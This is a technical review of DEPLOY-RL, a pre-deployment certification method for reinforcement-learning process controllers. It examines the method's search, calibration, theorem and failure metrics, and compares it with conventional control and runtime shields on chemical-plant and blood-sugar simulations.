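Random testing would spend most of its runs on conditions that the policy handles easily or has no chance of handling. The first stage therefore looks for the boundary where $f$ is close to 0.8. The program fits a Gaussian process to the runs so far, which gives a predicted score $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$ for every untested condition $x$. It then tests the condition with the highest value of

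$$a(x) = -\,|\mu(x) - 0.8| + 2\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

The weight $w$ is high for conditions that are common under the contract. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and two conditions both have an uncertainty of 0.03. The first has a predicted score of 0.82 and a weight of 2, so its value is 1.04. The second is slightly closer to the boundary, at 0.81, but its weight is only 0.2, so its value is 0.15. The program tests the first, because a mistake there would matter more often in use.

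As printed, the formula may overweight common conditions. Jang and colleagues scale the first two terms so that one subtracts at most 1 and the other adds at most 2. But $\gamma$ rises towards 2 during the search and $w$ can reach 5, so the last term can add almost 10. The program could then select a common condition that the policy handles easily over a rarer one at the boundary. However, the tests in the published plot cluster near the boundary, so the weights may have varied little in practice.

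The search needed 152 simulated runs per policy on average. A similar search without the weight needed 185, and two other testing methods needed 280 and 320.

### Calibration and a worked decision

In the second stage, a neural network called the certifier turns the search results into an estimated risk $\hat p$ between 0 and 1. Jang and colleagues trained it on 200 policies. Its estimates may be too low, so they measured its errors on about 500 other policies, trained with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds for each combination.

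They ran each calibration policy on fresh conditions drawn from the contract and labelled it unsafe if more than 5% of the runs failed. Safe policies get an error of zero, and unsafe ones get $1 - \hat p$, which is large if the certifier rated the policy safe. The safety margin, $q$, is the error at the 90% point when the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. With 500 policies, this is the 451st smallest error.

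Suppose 400 of the 500 calibration policies are safe and 100 are unsafe. The first 400 errors in the sorted list are then zero, and the 451st error is the 51st smallest among the unsafe policies. If the certifier gave the policy with that error a risk of 0.98, the margin is 0.02.

The program now assesses a new policy with an estimated risk of 0.04. Adding the margin gives 0.06, which is above the 0.05 threshold, so the program does not deploy the policy. It does not reject the policy either, because the estimate without the margin is below the threshold. It abstains, and the plant runs on robust MPC. If the estimated risk were 0.01, the sum would be 0.03 and the program would deploy the policy. If it were 0.08, the program would reject it.

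The calibration works only if the certifier gives most unsafe policies a risk close to 1. The 5% threshold applies to $\hat p$ as a failure rate, but the calibration compares $\hat p$ with a yes-or-no label. If a policy fails in 8% of runs and the certifier correctly estimates 0.08, the calibration records the estimate's error as 0.92. Fifty such policies among the 500 would raise the margin to 0.92, and the program could never deploy a policy.

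### Side-by-side scores

Jang and colleagues compared DEPLOY-RL with 14 alternatives on the Tennessee Eastman process and a simulated paper machine. For nine of the methods, the table gives the share of deployed controllers that failed, averaged over the two simulators.

| Method | How it handles limits | Failures among deployed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | No separate constraint | 29.4% |
| PID | Conventional control | 22.3% |
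| MPC | Limits in the optimisation | 18.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned multiplier in training | 14.2% |
| CPO | Constraint on each policy update | 12.8% |
| Robust MPC | Tightened limits in the optimisation | 11.2% |
| Recovery RL | Second learned policy for recovery | 10.6% |
| Ensemble gate | Tests the policy before deployment | 8.6% |
| DEPLOY-RL | Tests the policy before deployment | 4.4% |

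Constrained training cut the failure rate to less than half that of plain PPO, but none of the three constrained methods brought it close to zero, and two did worse than robust MPC.

DEPLOY-RL has an advantage over most methods in the table because it can decline to deploy a policy, so the other gates are a fairer comparison. When Jang and colleagues adjusted the methods so that each made a definite decision in 85% of cases, DEPLOY-RL's failure rate was 4.8%, compared with 7.2% for the best alternative, a gate using a similar search without the contract weight. This is a reduction of a third. The headline reduction of 49% is relative to the ensemble gate.

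The option to abstain accounts for much of DEPLOY-RL's low failure rate. Removing it raised the rate to 16.4%, more than removing the targeted search (12.0%) or the contract weight (8.2%) did. But when DEPLOY-RL abstains, the plant runs on robust MPC, which had a failure rate of 11.2% by the same measure. DEPLOY-RL abstained in 11.4% of cases. If all its other decisions were deployments, the failure rate including failures under robust MPC would be about 5.2%. It would be higher if some were rejections, because those plants would also need a conventional controller.

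The average also combines different failure rates for DEPLOY-RL: 3.7% on the paper machine and 5.1% on the Tennessee Eastman process, where it missed the 5% mark. The published breakdown covers only DEPLOY-RL, so the failure rates of PPO, CPO and the others on the Tennessee Eastman process alone are unknown.

### What counts as a failure

These percentages do not show how often a controller crossed a hazard limit. On the paper machine, the "safety constraints" keep the paper's weight and moisture close to their targets to maintain product quality. Jang and colleagues do not list the limits they used to calculate the violation rate for the Tennessee Eastman process.

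The weighted score can also pass a dangerous run. Suppose a policy is beyond a limit for 15% of a 48-hour run, or more than seven hours. If the tail term is 0.2 and recovery takes a fifth of the run, the score is

$$f = 1 - (0.5\times 0.15 + 0.3\times 0.2 + 0.2\times 0.2) = 0.825$$

and the run counts as a success. A reactor that spent three minutes above 3,000 kPa would lose almost nothing through the violation rate, although the plant's own interlock would have shut it down. In the other direction, a run can fail because the controller was slow to return to its setpoint without ever being near a hazard limit.

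DEPLOY-RL can label a policy safe even if it fails in 5% of runs, or about once every 40 days if the plant faces the same mix of conditions as the contract. The failures may all come from the stress conditions, which make up 30% of the mix, so a policy that never fails in normal operation could fail in one of every six stress runs and still qualify.

Alhazmi used a stricter and simpler measure on the same process, counting a failure whenever an interlock shut down the plant. Alhazmi studied language models that supervise conventional controllers, but also ran those controllers alone. The full conventional system has PI loops, adjustments that keep the feed composition right, and overrides that cut production as pressure approaches the limit. The reduced system has only the PI loops.

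| Conventional control | Trips in 39 main runs | Trips in 192 stress runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 3 |
| PI loops only | 15 | 57 |

All three trips of the full system came from one disturbance scenario, which Alhazmi repeated with different measurement noise. With the PI loops alone, the plant tripped in 30% of the stress runs. When the ratio of A to C in the feed changed, for example, the reactor pressure rose to 3,000 kPa within about four hours under the PI loops, while the full system kept the plant running.

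The high failure rates of PID and MPC in Jang and colleagues' table are therefore weak evidence that conventional control is unsafe on this plant, because the score penalises other things besides trips and Jang and colleagues do not say whether their PID controller had the overrides. A learned policy should be compared with the full conventional control system, including the overrides.

Trip counts also leave out time spent violating constraints and unnecessary interventions. In the stress runs, a simple rule-based supervisor on top of the PI loops had only one trip, fewer than the full system. But it averaged 38.8 time steps in violation of a constraint per run, compared with 3.4 for the full system, and it intervened in more than half of the runs that needed no help. An engineer would learn more from separate figures for trips, time beyond each limit and lost production than from a trip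 count or a weighted score.

### What the theorem bounds

Jang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{deployed and unsafe}) \le 10\%$$

This is the share of all assessed policies that are both unsafe and deployed. The comparison table instead shows the share of deployed policies that fail. Suppose the program assesses 1,000 policies and deploys 200, of which 80 are unsafe. Then 8% of the assessed policies are both unsafe and deployed, so the theorem holds, but 40% of the deployed policies are unsafe.

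An engineer about to start up a plant with a deployed policy needs the second figure. The measured 4.4% is encouraging, but the theorem does not guarantee it. If fewer than 10% of all policies were unsafe, a program that deployed all of them would also satisfy the theorem.

The proof also assumes that the new policy comes from the same source as the calibration policies. Engineers usually break this assumption by training many policies and submitting the best one. Jang and colleagues list selection bias as one way the assumption can fail. The problem is worse when high reward comes from operating near a limit, as on this plant, because the selected policy then tends to be one of the riskier ones.

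### When the contract is wrong

The theorem also applies only while the plant stays within the contract. Jang and colleagues measured how quickly the failure rate rises when it does not:

| Conditions in use | Failures among deployed |
|---|---|
| As in the contract | 4.4% |
| 10% mismatch | 7.2% |
| 30% mismatch | 19.4% |
| 30% mismatch, with recalibration | 9.2% |

The paper does not define the percentages, so it is unclear how large a change in feed or cooling a 30% mismatch represents. At 30% mismatch, the failure rate is nearly as high as PID's under the original conditions. A certifier trained on one of the two simulators and used on the other also did badly, with failure rates of 12–15%.

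Recalibration recovered about two thirds of the loss, but it requires examples of which policies fail under the new conditions. On a real plant, engineers would have to notice the shift, update the simulator to match and repeat the tests while the doubtful policy was not controlling the plant. That is feasible for a catalyst that ages over months, but not for the PC-Gym reactor's sudden jump in feed temperature, because the reactor would overheat long before the tests were finished.

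DEPLOY-RL makes its decision before the policy takes over and does not check individual actions afterwards. A barrier filter or predictive shield would check each action, but the comparison included neither. The closest method in the comparison was Recovery RL, which switches to its second policy when a learned estimate of the risk is too high. It had the lowest failure rate of the methods without a gate.

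Alhazmi ran a predictive check on this plant to screen the language models' proposals. The check simulated each proposal six hours ahead, with perfect knowledge of the plant's state and the current disturbance. Three of the 156 supervised runs still ended in a trip, all because the stripper overfilled or ran empty. The models had made several changes that were acceptable one at a time, and the stripper's level took 11 to 22 hours to reach its limit. The gate on the simulated distillation column had the same weakness with slow drift. On a plant with a large recycle, a shield has to simulate further ahead or require each simulation to end in a region known to be safe.

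### Constrained methods with and without a shield

The missing comparison has been made for a different process, the control of blood sugar. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight constrained methods to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on others who responded differently to insulin. This resembles moving a policy from one reactor to another with different heat transfer.

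The main measure was the share of time that blood sugar stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL. This share fell by 8 to 13 percentage points on the new patients for seven of the eight methods. CPO fell from 87.3% to 76.7%, and PPO-Lagrangian from 85.3% to 75.2%. The eighth method had kept even its training patient in range only 36.7% of the time, so its score had little room to fall.

Kwon and colleagues then added a predictive shield without retraining the policies. A neural network, adapted to each patient from recent measurements, predicted blood sugar for the policy's most probable actions, and the shield made the dangerous actions less likely. For type 2 patients with an insulin pump, time in range rose from 81.5% to 95.1% with CPO and from 78.8% to 93.0% with PPO-Lagrangian. For those without a pump, time in range rose only 4.5 percentage points with PPO-Lagrangian, and blood sugar fluctuated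 more than before. With the weakest method, time in range stayed below 46% in every group, because the shield could select only from a poor policy's most probable actions.

This is good evidence that a runtime check can recover much of what constrained training loses under shift, but an engineer could not copy this shield for a hazard limit, because it lowers the probability of a dangerous action without ruling it out. Kwon and colleagues also switched off its predictions between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range centered on the lower limit of 70, because small errors there caused repeated unnecessary corrections. On a reactor with a limit of 360 K, the equivalent would be a shield that stopped predicting just below that limit.
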